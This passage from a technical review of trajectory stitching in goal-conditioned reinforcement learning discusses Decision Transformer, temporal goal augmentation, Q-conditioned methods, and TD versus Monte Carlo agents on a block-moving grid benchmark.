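In the mazes, the agent controls either a ball, which it pushes with forces in two directions, or a simulated walking robot called an ant. Positions are continuous, so two trajectories that pass through the same overlap will come close to each other without sharing exactly the same state. The agent therefore has to treat similar states as interchangeable, which isn't necessary in the five-state world.

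### How Decision Transformer and RvS did

Both methods struggled to reach goals in other regions. Ghugare and colleagues show their results as plots, but *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* lists success rates for RvS in the ball mazes: 17% in umaze, 1% in medium and 3% in large.

They then tried two common remedies on DT. Training on 10 million transitions instead of 1 million barely improved its average success in the ball mazes. Adding layers to the Transformer had no effect, although larger networks helped in the later block-moving experiments of Bortkiewicz and colleagues.

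*MGDA* (Lei, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tested a wider range of data on the same mazes using DWSL, an imitation method that gives more weight to actions on better routes to the goal.

| Maze | 100,000 transitions | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umaze | 50% | 51% | 56% | 64% |
| Medium | 21% | 22% | 24% | 28% |
| Large | 11% | 16% | 16% | 21% |

The table shows a slow rise of between 7 and 14 percentage points with a thousand times as much data, although Lei and colleagues conclude that more data does not improve generalisation. This rise is consistent with the argument of Ghugare and colleagues, who claim only that more data does not guarantee generalisation. Training on denser data around the missing pairs may still make a network's predictions for them somewhat better.

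*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls poor stitching the central limitation of Decision Transformer (DT), because DT learns to imitate sequences that actually occurred. The survey adds that DT is not weak in general, and that TD-style updates are most useful when a task requires joining trajectories.

### Temporal data augmentation

If the trouble is that certain pairs are missing, a programmer can try to add them. In image recognition, data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, for instance cropped ones. Ghugare and colleagues alter the goal instead. Their procedure adds about five lines of code to an imitation method:

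1. Before training, sort all recorded states into groups of neighbours with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The researchers used 20 groups for umaze, 40 for medium and 80 for large.
2. Draw a training example in the usual way: a state s, the recorded action a, and a goal g from later in the same trajectory.
3. With probability one half, go on to replace the goal. Otherwise keep g and skip to the last step.
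4. Look up the group that contains g.
5. Pick a random state w from that group to act as a waypoint. It may come from any trajectory.
6. Pick a new goal from the states that follow w in its own trajectory.
7. Train the policy to choose action a in state s for the goal it now has.

In the five-state world, each state would form its own group. Suppose the program draws state 2, the action "up" and the goal 3. The waypoint is then also state 3, but it may come from the other trajectory, where state 4 follows. The new example trains the policy to go up from state 2 when the goal is 4, which adds the missing pair to the training data.

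The recorded action usually still makes sense because it leads to g, g is close to w, and a recorded path runs from w to the new goal. An earlier method swapped in random goals from other trajectories without looking for a waypoint. Lei, Zhang and Wang found that it did poorly on every task in the ball mazes. Many random goals are impossible to reach from the given state, and others would require a different action.

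Ghugare and colleagues prove a limited guarantee. A policy that changes context once during a trip can reach at least as many goals as one that never changes, and further changes can only add to the set. Temporal augmentation approximately samples the goals of a policy that changes once. The proof assumes that nearby states are about equally likely to follow a given state and action:

|p₊(g | s, a) − p₊(w | s, a)| ≤ L‖g − w‖

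where L is a constant. A wall can break this assumption. Two points on either side of a thin wall are close in a straight line but may be far apart on foot, and k-means may put them in the same group. The method therefore depends on a distance between states that reflects how easily the agent can get from one to the other, at least locally. Ghugare and colleagues name this as its main limitation.

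Augmentation worked well even with plain straight-line distance. It improved RvS on five of the six ball and ant tasks. Grouping by position alone could raise the scores further, but this requires the programmer to know which parts of the state matter. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* reports ball-maze results for two variants of the method, which it calls state augmentation and goal augmentation.

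| Maze | RvS | RvS, state augmentation | RvS, goal augmentation | DT, state augmentation | DT, goal augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umaze | 17% | 97% | 76% | 65% | 54% |
| Medium | 1% | 55% | 21% | 55% | 62% |
| Large | 3% | 38% | 31% | 35% | 39% |

In umaze, the same kind of network with the same recordings went from a 17% success rate to 97% once its training included pairs from different trajectories. The missing pairs must therefore account for most of the original failure there, since the network could evidently control the ball and complete trips of that length. In the large maze, even the best variant reached only 39%, and the cause of the remaining failures is less clear.

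Ghugare and colleagues also tried the method on images, using the difference between pixels as the distance. It helped RvS on all four tasks and DT on three. One task involved reward instead of a goal. An agent had to pick up two keys and return to its starting point, with a reward of 1 for each key, but each of the two policies used to collect the data had picked up only one key. At test time the researchers asked the agent for a return of 2, which no recorded trajectory had achieved.

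The MGDA method of Lei, Zhang and Wang addresses the problem of walls. It trains a model to predict the effect of an action and accepts a waypoint only if the model predicts that the agent can reach the original goal from it in one step. With this check, DWSL reached 72% in umaze, 53% in medium and 37% in large after training on 100,000 transitions, which is better than plain DWSL did with a thousand times as much data. The benefit was inconsistent on images of the two larger mazes.

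### Conditioning on the chance of success

In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) keep the goals unchanged and give the policy an extra input, an estimate of the chance of reaching the goal. With a suitable reward, this chance equals the action value Q, hence "Q-conditioned" in the title.

First, a generative network learns which goals tend to follow each state and action in the recordings, and uses this to estimate Q(s, a, g), the chance of reaching the goal, for every training example. The policy then learns to reproduce the recorded action from the state, the goal and this estimate. Finally, the model learns to predict the highest Q for a given state and goal. At test time, it predicts this maximum and the policy uses it, with the state and goal, to choose an action.

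To predict a maximum instead of an average, the method uses expectile regression, a form of squared error that treats the two directions differently:

loss = |m − 1(Δ < 0)| · Δ², where Δ = Q − Q̂

Here Q̂ is the prediction, and 1(Δ < 0) equals 1 if the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. With m = 0.5, underestimates and overestimates count equally, and the prediction settles on the average. With m = 0.99, an underestimate counts 99 times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction moves towards the top of the recorded values. Lei and colleagues prove that it approaches the maximum in the data as m approaches 1. In practice, very high values of m sometimes reduced performance.

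The method outperformed both kinds of goal augmentation in all the ball mazes. Its advantage over temporal augmentation was smaller with the ant. The estimated probability that it would do better than temporal augmentation on a randomly chosen task was 62% with the ant and 78% with the ball. In the large ant maze, most methods scored close to zero.

Why it can stitch is less clear than the results suggest. Lei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small world much like the five-state one, where they put the chance of reaching the goal by the correct action at one half. That is the chance under the pooled policy, but they train their estimator on goals from the same trajectory as the state. For those goals, the exact chance is zero for both the correct and the wrong action, so taking the maximum cannot reveal the correct one. The theorem does not explain the stitching either, because it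 concerns the highest value in the data and does not cover pairs missing from the data. Any success on new pairs must therefore come from the networks' ability to generalise between similar states, which is possible in a continuous maze but not with a table.

Lei and colleagues also adapted the method to tasks that specify a return, and tested it on six of the original D4RL ant mazes. Its average score was 53 out of 100, compared with 21 for DT and 72 for implicit Q-learning, a TD method. Lei and colleagues describe these datasets as lacking complete trajectories from start to goal, but this is hard to reconcile with the audit by Ghugare and colleagues, so the region-based mazes are better evidence of stitching.

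*QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses a different generative network, which can calculate probabilities exactly. The paper also explains why the original DT gets so little help from its usual input, the reward still to come. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, every state in a failed trajectory gets the label 0, even states from which the goal was easy to reach. In one D4RL ant maze, the paper reports that this label distinguished better from worse choices for only 25% of state-action pairs, compared with 92% for its Q estimate. The new estimator still learns from goals in the same trajectory, so it too relies on generalisation between states to deal with missing pairs.

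### Representations and planners

Lawson and colleagues change how the network represents the goal. Suppose a policy can get from its current state to a waypoint, and the goal often comes after that waypoint. If training gives the waypoint and the goal similar representations, the policy will take the same action when asked for either one. In the five-state world, the representation of state 4 would resemble that of state 3, so the policy would go up from state 2.

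They compared several ways to learn such codes alongside behavioural cloning. Contrastive learning pulls together the codes of states from the same trajectory and pushes apart those of randomly paired states. It therefore only ever pushes apart the codes of states that never share a trajectory, such as 2 and 4. Their method, BYOL-γ, predicts the codes of future states in the same trajectory and never pushes codes apart. They also tried learning the codes with TD updates.

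| Method | Average success on eight OGBench datasets |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 26% |
| With contrastive codes | 27% |
| With TD codes | 32% |
| With BYOL-γ codes | 35% |

A method without TD updates matched or slightly exceeded one with them on average, although TD did better in the ant mazes without images. All the methods left a considerable gap. Most of these tests also involve longer trips than those in training, so they do not isolate the effect of new state-goal pairs as the region-based mazes do. Contrastive codes have been more useful elsewhere. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (2025) reports an improvement of more than 40% across 13 compositional tasks with a real robot arm.

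Planning can also join trajectories. The diffusion planner in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* learns from short pieces of trajectory. At test time it generates several pieces together, adjusts each to fit its neighbours where they overlap, and merges them into one path. It solved every test in all three region-based ball mazes. An earlier diffusion planner that generates the whole path as a single piece scored 0% in umaze, 30% in medium and 0% in large. Both learn by imitation, so imitation can support stitching when the planning procedure joins the pieces, a step that networks lack when they must output the next action directly.

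TD learning still has an advantage in some settings. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a planner that generates intermediate goals and does better than policies without a planner on most of OGBench's stitching datasets. HIQL, which also sets intermediate goals but learns their values with TD updates, remains ahead in some ant and humanoid mazes, probably because these updates can carry information about a goal from one trajectory to another, as in the five-state example.

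## The design of a block-moving grid

It is hard to prove that a test in a continuous maze contains only familiar states. Bortkiewicz and colleagues avoid this problem by using a small square grid. The machine learning conference ICML lists a later version of their work as *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*. Some cells of the grid hold boxes, others are targets, and the agent must carry every box to a target. Most of the design choices rule out some explanation for failure other than the new combination of states and goals.

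### An open grid in place of Sokoban

The grid was based on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a version with four boxes on an eight-by-eight board and notes that some moves make a level unsolvable. *PACE* (2026) gives the standard example of a box pushed into a corner, which is stuck there because the player cannot pull. An agent that can combine two familiar trips might still fail because of one careless push many moves earlier.

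The agent can pick up boxes and put them down again, so it can undo any mistake. It can reach every layout from every other, and the shortest path between two layouts is the same length in both directions.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues also removed the walls, which make distances hard to judge. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, using the simulated ant in a U-shaped corridor. Their baseline critic represents the state and the goal as points and uses the straight-line distance between them to estimate how hard the goal is to reach. When a goal was just behind a wall but a long walk away, this critic tended to steer the ant into the wall. On a benchmark with walls, a researcher could mistake this fault for an inability to stitch. On the open grid, the length of the shortest route between two cells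 is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them.

Walls would also complicate comparisons between small and large networks. In a maze for a simulated humanoid, Klein and colleagues found that a 64-layer network with a curved geometry, which suits branching corridors better, outperformed a standard network of 1,024 layers. They suggest that very deep standard networks use part of their capacity to learn the shape of the maze. The open grid has no maze to learn, so this cannot explain why a larger network does better there, if it does.

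### Countable states and six actions

The agent observes one integer per cell, which encodes everything about that cell. The goal is a second grid with the boxes in their desired positions. The coloured target markers in the published pictures are only for human viewers, and the agent's current state contains no information about the targets.

The boxes are interchangeable, so a layout is defined by which cells are occupied. Three boxes on a four-by-four grid have (16 × 15 × 14) / 6 = 560 layouts, and eight boxes on a five-by-five grid have 1,081,575. A full state also includes the agent's position and whether it is carrying a box. If the agent can stand on any cell, the smaller grid has 16 × (560 + 120) = 10,880 states, where 120 is the number of layouts of the two remaining boxes when the agent is carrying the third. A computer can easily list all these states and check which ones occurred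 in training.

Researchers can also make trajectories cross less often by adding boxes, without changing the images or the physics. Bortkiewicz and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, and a fly in an empty room, which rarely does.

The agent has six actions: four moves, lifting a box and putting one down. With continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, many methods train a second network to find actions that the critic rates highly, and a failure could then come from either network. With six actions, the program can compute every action value and choose directly. It draws actions from the distribution

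π(a | s, g) = exp(Q(s, a, g) / τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b, g) / τ)

where the sum runs over all six actions and τ is called the temperature. At a low temperature the agent almost always takes the best action, and at a high one it acts almost at random. The training program adjusts τ to keep the entropy, a measure of randomness, close to 1.1. This is about ln 3, the entropy of an even choice between three of the six actions.

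The agent acts with this randomness during tests too, so even one with accurate action values will waste some moves. Each attempt lasts only 100 steps, so longer tasks leave fewer steps to spare. Exploration can also be difficult, because the agents that learn from rewards receive a reward of 1 when all the boxes are in place and 0 otherwise.

### Three stitching regimes

Bortkiewicz and colleagues define three regimes by comparing the test with the replay buffer, which stores the recorded trajectories the agent learns from. In the table, s is the start, g is the goal, and w, w′ and w″ are waypoints.

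| Regime | Trips in the training data | Trip in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No stitching | complete trips of the same kind as the test trip | a new complete trip from s to g |
| Exact stitching | s to w and w to g, but none from s to g | s to g |
| Generalised stitching | s to w′ and w″ to g, with no waypoint that links s to g | s to g |

The five-state example illustrates exact stitching. In generalised stitching, information can pass from one trip to the other only if the network treats w′ and w″ as similar.

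In the no-stitching setting, the program places the boxes at random and sets a different random layout as the goal. The researchers used it mainly to check their implementations and compare training settings. An agent that fails here has a problem unrelated to stitching.

### The Quarters task

The Quarters task tests exact stitching. It divides the board into quarters, each three by three on a six-by-six grid. In training, all the boxes start in one quarter and the goal places them in an adjacent one. In the test, the goal lies in the diagonally opposite quarter.

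Suppose the boxes start in the north-west and must be moved to the south-east. This task never appears in training, but transfers from the north-west to the north-east and from the north-east to the south-east do. The same north-eastern layout can be the end of the first transfer and the start of the second, so it can serve as a waypoint.

The agents should be familiar with all the test starts and goals from training. Four boxes have 126 possible layouts within a quarter, and there are eight ways to move from one quarter to an adjacent one, which gives 8 × 126² = 127,008 training tasks. The agents train for 500 million steps, enough for at least five million attempts, so each task comes up at least 39 times on average. With fewer boxes, each task comes up more often.

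As in the six-cell grid, however, the test trips are longer than the training trips. If positions are random, a box is on average 3.9 steps from a target in the adjacent quarter and 6 steps from one in the diagonal quarter. To move four boxes, the agent makes four loaded trips and three return trips, and lifts and puts down each box. Without wasted moves, an adjacent transfer takes roughly 35 actions and a diagonal one 50. The limit is 100. Training a second agent directly on diagonal transfers would show how much of any drop in success comes from length alone.

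### Closed and open tests

Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test closed if the agent can carry out every solution without leaving the states it encountered in training. They call a test open if typical efficient solutions are likely to pass through states the agent never encountered in training. In an open test, the agent may therefore fail because the input is unfamiliar.

They classify Quarters as open but do not calculate how much of the state space is unfamiliar. Suppose each training attempt stays within the two adjacent quarters it uses. Those quarters have 18 cells, so two boxes can be placed in 153 ways. The board has four such pairs of quarters, which gives 612 layouts, but this counts the 4 × 36 = 144 layouts within a single quarter twice, because every quarter belongs to two pairs. That leaves 612 − 144 = 468 different layouts. The other 162 layouts on the board, which have one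 box in each of two opposite quarters, would be unfamiliar.

| Boxes | All layouts | Fit within two adjacent quarters | Do not fit | Share that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 630 | 468 | 162 | 26% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 2,928 | 4,212 | 59% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 11,736 | 47,169 | 80% |

With one box, every layout is familiar, so the test is closed with respect to the boxes. With two, the agent creates an unseen state if it carries the first box straight from the north-west to the south-east and puts it down, because the boxes are then in opposite quarters. It can avoid this by leaving the first box in the north-east, taking the second through the north-east to the south-east, and then moving the first box there too.

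This safer route requires the agent to put down and lift a box one extra time. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, these two extra actions lower the return by about 2%, so maximizing the return slightly favors the route through unfamiliar states.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare the problem to one in imitation learning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that a learner's choices affect which inputs it receives next. On the grid, one misplaced box puts the agent in a state where its action values may be wrong, and it may then misplace another.

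Exploration weakens the assumption behind the count, because nothing confines the agent to two quarters and it may carry boxes anywhere early in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that an open test becomes effectively closed if the training trajectories cover nearly all the relevant states. Training is long enough for this to be possible even with four boxes, since 500 million steps is about 8,500 per layout.

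But the replay buffer holds at most 10,000 steps from each of the 1,024 parallel copies of the environment, or about 10 million steps, which is 2% of the total. States from early exploration therefore disappear from the buffer, and the network may forget what it learned from them. The number of unseen layouts in an experiment depends on where the agent went and how far back one counts.

Adding boxes to Quarters makes the test harder in at least three ways. The agent has to track more objects, it needs more steps, and a larger share of the layouts may be unfamiliar. The one-box test gives the clearest evidence about new state-goal pairs, although its trips are still longer than those in training.

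### The Few-to-Many task

In the Few-to-Many task, some boxes start on their targets during training, but none do in the test. With three boxes, for example, one may start in place during training, so the agent has to move only two, whereas in the test it has to move all three.

This test is closed because the targets are part of the goal, not the state. The program spreads the boxes evenly over the whole board, so during training the agent can meet any of the 2,300 layouts of three boxes on a five-by-five grid. If the agent misplaces a box during the test, the result is still a layout it could have met in training. Only the pairing of a layout with a goal is new, which makes a failure easier to interpret than in Quarters.

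Having more boxes to move complicates the test because it makes the sequence of trips longer. Moving two boxes takes at least three trips, counting the returns, and moving three takes at least five. An agent might handle every new pairing of layout and goal but lose track of the longer sequence. In terms from the study of language, the task therefore tests productivity as well as systematicity.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues class Few-to-Many as generalised stitching. They argue that training never begins with all the boxes out of place, so no recorded trip leads from the test start to any waypoint. This argument depends on what counts as the same start. Suppose the boxes are on cells a, b and c, and the test goal is d, e and f:

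1. In training, the same layout can be the start for a different goal, a, d and e, because the box on a is then already in place.
2. If the agent moves the box from c to d first, it passes through the layout a, b and d.
3. That layout is a valid training start for the goal d, e and f, because the box on d is already in place.

The training data can therefore contain one trip from the test start to a waypoint and another from that waypoint to the test goal, which matches the definition of exact stitching. The task counts as generalised stitching only if the same layout with a different goal counts as a different start. A TD learner's success on Few-to-Many is weak evidence that it can connect dissimilar waypoints, since it may be able to propagate value through shared ones.

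### Whether the held-out pairs stay unseen

Bortkiewicz and colleagues say the benchmark's design ensures that training never includes the test combinations of start and goal. The program never sets these combinations as training tasks, but they can still enter the training data through the agent's behaviour and the relabelling of goals.

The agent can lift a box that started in place and put it somewhere else. If the other boxes are still out of place, the agent is now in the situation the designers meant to reserve for the test. If it then completes the task, the recording contains a full solution.

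The agent does not have to reach its assigned goal to produce a recorded solution to a task in which no box starts in place. If it moves all three boxes to new cells during an attempt, relabelling can make the later layout the goal for the earlier one. This could happen most easily early in training, when the agent's actions are least directed.

Random goals can also bring new combinations of states and goals into training. For DQN, an agent that uses a form of Q-learning with a neural network, half of the relabelled goals come from later in the same trajectory and the other half are random states. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hindsight Experience Replay* that a program can replay a trajectory with any goal because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. In their experiments with a robot arm, random goals worked worst of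 the four strategies they compared.

Random goals will often produce held-out pairs. With three boxes on a five-by-five grid, 1,540 of the 2,300 layouts share no occupied cell with the current one. If all layouts were equally common in the buffer, 67% of random goals would create a pair with no box in place. Since half of the relabelled goals are random, these pairs would make up about a third of all relabelled examples.

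The recorded trajectory rarely reaches the random goal in such a pair, so the MC version of DQN usually learns a value of 0 for the pair, even if the goal is within easy reach. The TD version relies on its estimate for the next state, which may be well above 0 if one box is in place there, because such pairs are familiar from training. Random goals therefore train the TD version to join trips, but make the MC version less likely to attempt it. Comparing the two versions measures this effect together with any difference in how well they generalise.

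The benchmark also includes contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), an MC method that does without rewards. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, apply contrastive learning to the critic itself, so that it gives high scores to goals from the same trajectory (the positive examples) and low scores to random ones (the negative examples). They prove that the ideal critic is

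f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of drawing g from the future that follows s and a, and p(g) is its probability in the data as a whole. If g never follows s and a, the ideal value is minus infinity.

The code that Eysenbach and colleagues published pairs each state and action in a batch with every other entry's future state as a negative example. A batch of 256, the size used on the grid, contains 256 positive pairs and 65,280 negative ones. Held-out pairs can be among the negatives, and training then lowers their scores. If CRL still succeeds on pairs that have no positive examples, its network must be generalising from other pairs despite this. Eysenbach and colleagues show that C-learning, another method in the benchmark, is also contrastive.

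A held-out pair is therefore better defined as one where no recorded trajectory leads from the start to the goal, since the network may still have received the pair as input. Random goals fit this definition because they add the pair without adding a route. Displaced boxes are a more serious problem because they can add the route as well.

An audit like the one Ghugare and colleagues made of the D4RL mazes would be easier on the grid, where states repeat exactly. A program could search each trajectory for an earlier and a later layout with no occupied cell in common. Bortkiewicz and colleagues rely on the construction of the task and do not report how often such pairs occur. If they were common, the training program could exclude them, for example by ending an attempt as soon as the agent lifts a box that started in place.

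## What agents do on the block-moving grid

Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested five agents on the grid. DQN, which learns from rewards, had a TD version and an MC version. So did C-learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish states that come later in a trajectory from random ones. The fifth agent was contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), an MC method. Comparing the two versions of DQN or C-learning shows the effect of the learning rule with most other things held equal.

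Each agent collected 500 million transitions. In most experiments, its critic was a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The researchers trained each agent with five random seeds and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. With five runs, this is roughly the average of the middle three, so one lucky or failed run has little effect.

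Agents are scored by success rate, and an attempt succeeds only if every box ends on a target. An agent that delivers three of four boxes scores the same as one that never moves. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of delivering each box, it would complete 50% of one-box tasks and about 6% of four-box tasks. Some decline in success rate is therefore expected as boxes are added, even if the agent handles each box equally well.

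The researchers did not run every agent in every experiment, which limits some of the comparisons.

| Experiment | Grid | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters, up to four boxes | 6×6 | DQN (TD), C-learning (MC), CRL |
| Few-to-Many, varying how many boxes start in place | 5×5 | DQN (TD), C-learning (MC), CRL |
| Few-to-Many, three boxes with one in place | 5×5 | all five |
| Few-to-Many with a larger critic | 4×4 and 5×5 | all five |
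| Few-to-Many with a quasimetric critic, three boxes | 5×5 and 6×6 | CRL with and without the change |

### One box in Quarters

In Quarters, agents train on transfers between adjacent quarters of the board and are tested on diagonal ones. With one box, DQN was almost perfect on both. CRL and the Monte Carlo version of C-learning had a large generalisation gap.

This gap is what we would expect from the five-state example. Unfamiliar layouts cannot explain it, because one box can occupy any cell during training. The time limit cannot explain it either, because DQN completes the diagonal trip in time.

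However, DQN differs from the other two agents in more than its TD updates. It learns from rewards, and random goals help it join trips but can lower CRL's scores for diagonal pairs. The comparison also leaves out the MC version of DQN and the TD version of C-learning. Running all five agents on the one-box test would show how much of DQN's advantage comes from the TD update.

### The four-box failure

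The gap widened for all three agents as the researchers added boxes. Only DQN kept a meaningful success rate on the diagonal transfers, and that also fell to 0% with four boxes.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the number of states outgrows what TD updates can stitch. The other is that the agent creates layouts it has never seen, for instance by carrying one box straight across the diagonal, and then acts badly in them. The researchers watched the agents and saw more failures of this second kind as the number of boxes grew.

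The two explanations call for different remedies. If TD updates cannot join the trips, the agent needs a better way to pass value between them. If the agent fails in unfamiliar layouts, its value estimates may be correct for the layouts it has visited, and it needs to stay in those or learn to act well in new ones.

Indirect evidence favours unfamiliar layouts as the explanation for the failures. If training attempts stay within their two quarters, the share of layouts that the agent never sees in training rises from 0% with one box to 80% with four, and DQN's success falls over the same range. This alone is weak evidence, because the tasks also get longer and involve more objects. Few-to-Many provides better evidence because all its layouts are familiar. CRL did well when tested on moving four boxes after training to move only three, and DQN did at least as well in the harder versions of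 that task, so these agents can handle four boxes. The comparison is imperfect, because the boxes in Few-to-Many travel about three steps each on average, while those in a diagonal transfer travel six.

Two experiments could settle whether unfamiliar layouts cause the agent's failures. In the first, the agent would be unable to put down a box if this created a layout that never occurred in training. It could still solve the task by taking all the boxes through an adjacent quarter. If its success recovered, unfamiliar layouts were the problem. In the second, some training attempts would start with boxes in both the north-west and the south-east, and with all the targets in the north-east. This would make the missing layouts familiar without requiring any diagonal transfer.

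Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest a remedy similar to the first experiment. They propose that online agents stay close to the states they know, much as some offline methods already discourage actions that are rare in the recordings.

Extra boxes may also reduce TD learning's advantage over direct estimates where every layout is familiar, because trajectories cross less often when there are more boxes. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* proves that TD's errors in estimating how much better one state or action is than another depend on how soon trajectories cross. It gives simple examples in which TD's advantage is enormous and others in which it vanishes.

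### Monte Carlo agents in Few-to-Many

In the first Few-to-Many experiment, the researchers varied how many boxes started on their targets during training. When none did, the training task was the same as the test, so this version shows how well an agent does after practising the test directly. Quarters has no such control. The gap grew for all three agents as more boxes started in place. DQN had the highest success in the harder versions.

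The second experiment used three boxes, one of which started in place during training. Of the five agents, all but the MC version of DQN had a fairly small gap, and the TD version of DQN had almost none. CRL and the MC version of C-learning, which had struggled to generalise with a single box in Quarters, could move three boxes after practising with two.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that MC methods can stitch when the test stays within familiar states. Familiar states cannot be the whole explanation, because the one-box version of Quarters has them too. The tasks also differ in how closely the new start-goal pairs resemble those seen in training. In Few-to-Many, training can pair a test start with a goal that differs from the test goal in only one cell. In Quarters, training never pairs a start in the north-west with a goal in the south-east. A network that interpolates between similar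 pairs would therefore do much better on Few-to-Many.

The structure of CRL's critic makes such interpolation likely. One network turns the state and action into a list of 64 numbers, another does the same for the goal, and the score depends only on these two lists. The researchers' published settings use a dot product, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A table of these scores, with state-action pairs as rows and goals as columns, has rank at most 64, although three boxes on a five-by-five grid have 2,300 possible goals. The critic therefore cannot memorise a separate score for every combination of state, action and goal, and the scores it learns for some combinations constrain the others. The researchers attribute the MC results to "implicit stitching on the representation level". Low rank, which Netanyahu and colleagues relied on for their guarantee about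 missing combinations, is one way this could happen, but the researchers did not test the mechanism.

The agents may also have moved all three boxes in some training attempts and learned directly from these recorded solutions. Until someone counts such attempts, the MC results show that the agents can solve tasks they were not assigned in training, which is a slightly weaker result than solving tasks with no recorded solution.

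### The weak version of DQN

The MC version of DQN did poorly, which matters because the two versions of DQN provide one of only two matched comparisons of TD and MC learning. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think exploration is the most likely cause of the poor result. An agent that rarely completes a task collects few useful examples, which keeps it from improving.

Training on random goals is another possible explanation, because it leads the MC version to assign a value of 0 even to many goals within easy reach. Training both versions on data collected by the TD agent could separate the two explanations. If the MC version then caught up, poor exploration would be the cause.

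*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) provides some evidence that MC learning can fall behind TD learning even when training and testing draw on the same start-goal pairs. The agents moved around an empty eight-by-eight grid and received a reward only at the goal. Over the last 100 of 500 training attempts, TD agents succeeded 44% of the time and MC agents 22%. The MC version of DQN may also do poorly partly because it learns slowly from sparse rewards, a problem unrelated to stitching.

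Dash trained each kind of agent with 20 seeds. TD agents that differed only in their seed had final success rates ranging from 26% to 67%. Training on the block-moving grid is far longer, which may reduce this variation, but five seeds are still few for judging small differences between methods.

The study also introduces a way to find where an agent fails. For a fixed goal, the program records which cell the agent would move to from every other cell. Following these moves shows whether each start leads to the goal, to a dead end or into a loop. In 54% of the 7,760 combinations of a trained agent and a goal, at least half of the grid led to the same wrong destination. If the agent would step into the goal from no more than half of the neighbouring cells, its success rate for that goal was usually below 25%. In the main setting, 92% of the goals flagged by this rule had low success rates,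 and the rule identified 93% of all low-success goals.

The same analysis could help explain the four-box failure in Quarters. The board has about 2.4 million states with four boxes, if the agent can stand on any cell. A computer could follow the agent's preferred action from each state and check whether the traps lie in unfamiliar layouts.

### Larger critics

Bortkiewicz and colleagues then replaced the small critic with one that had eight hidden layers of 1,024 units and roughly a hundred times as many connections between hidden layers. Test success rose and the generalisation gap narrowed for both TD and MC methods. The MC version of DQN, the TD version of C-learning and CRL gained the most.

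The original abstract states that the difference between TD and MC methods is significantly smaller than the difference between small and large networks. The later version, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, omits this comparison and reports that TD's advantage shrinks as networks grow. The later claim is easier to defend, because the effect of network size depends on the two sizes compared, and the smaller network here, with two layers of 256 units, is quite small.

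The experiment covers only Few-to-Many, so it does not show whether a larger critic would help CRL with one box in Quarters, where TD had its clearest advantage, or DQN with four boxes.

The larger critic also has shortcut connections between layers and a different activation function. This design follows *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, in which Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained very deep CRL agents to control simulated robots and found that depth helped much less without these features. The improvement on the grid may therefore depend on the design as well as the size.

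A larger network may help an online agent by generalising better from the same data, and also by exploring better and so collecting more useful data. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by training three networks at once. A collector acted in the environment, while a deep learner and a shallow learner trained only on the collector's data. With a deep collector, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments. With a shallow collector, both learners did poorly, so a larger network could not compensate for bad data.

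On the block-moving grid, each agent collected its own data, so any effect of critic size on recombination is mixed with its effect on the data collected. An agent with a larger critic may even encounter more of the held-out pairs during training. If a small and a large critic learned from the same buffer, any remaining difference in the gap would be better evidence that size improves recombination.

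### Why more layers did not help Decision Transformer

Ghugare and colleagues argue that imitation methods should not be expected to stitch even with very large datasets and models, and adding layers to Decision Transformer did not help in their mazes. The grid results seem to contradict this, but the agents on the grid learn a critic and collect their own data, whereas Decision Transformer learns offline by imitating recorded actions. Wang and colleagues varied depth in some settings that fall between these two.

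| Method | Training | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| TD and MC critics on the block-moving grid | online | smaller gap |
| CRL on ten robot tasks | online | large gains on all ten |
| Three TD methods on robot tasks | online | no gain beyond four layers |
| CRL on three OGBench datasets | offline | sharp decline on two, slight gain on an ant stitching maze |
| Goal-conditioned cloning on the same ant maze | offline | gain |
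| Decision Transformer in the region-based mazes | offline | none |

Whether the agent collects its own data seems to matter more than whether it learns a critic. CRL improved greatly with deeper networks online but mostly got worse with them offline. A larger network cannot supply data missing from offline recordings, whereas an online agent will visit more useful states as it improves.

The gain for goal-conditioned cloning is an exception, because this method imitates recorded actions and learns offline, as Decision Transformer does. The gain is consistent with the argument of Ghugare and colleagues, who claim only that imitation is not guaranteed to succeed on missing state-goal pairs. A change in the network can still lead to a better rule. The exception does suggest that the failure of extra layers in Decision Transformer does not extend to all imitation methods.

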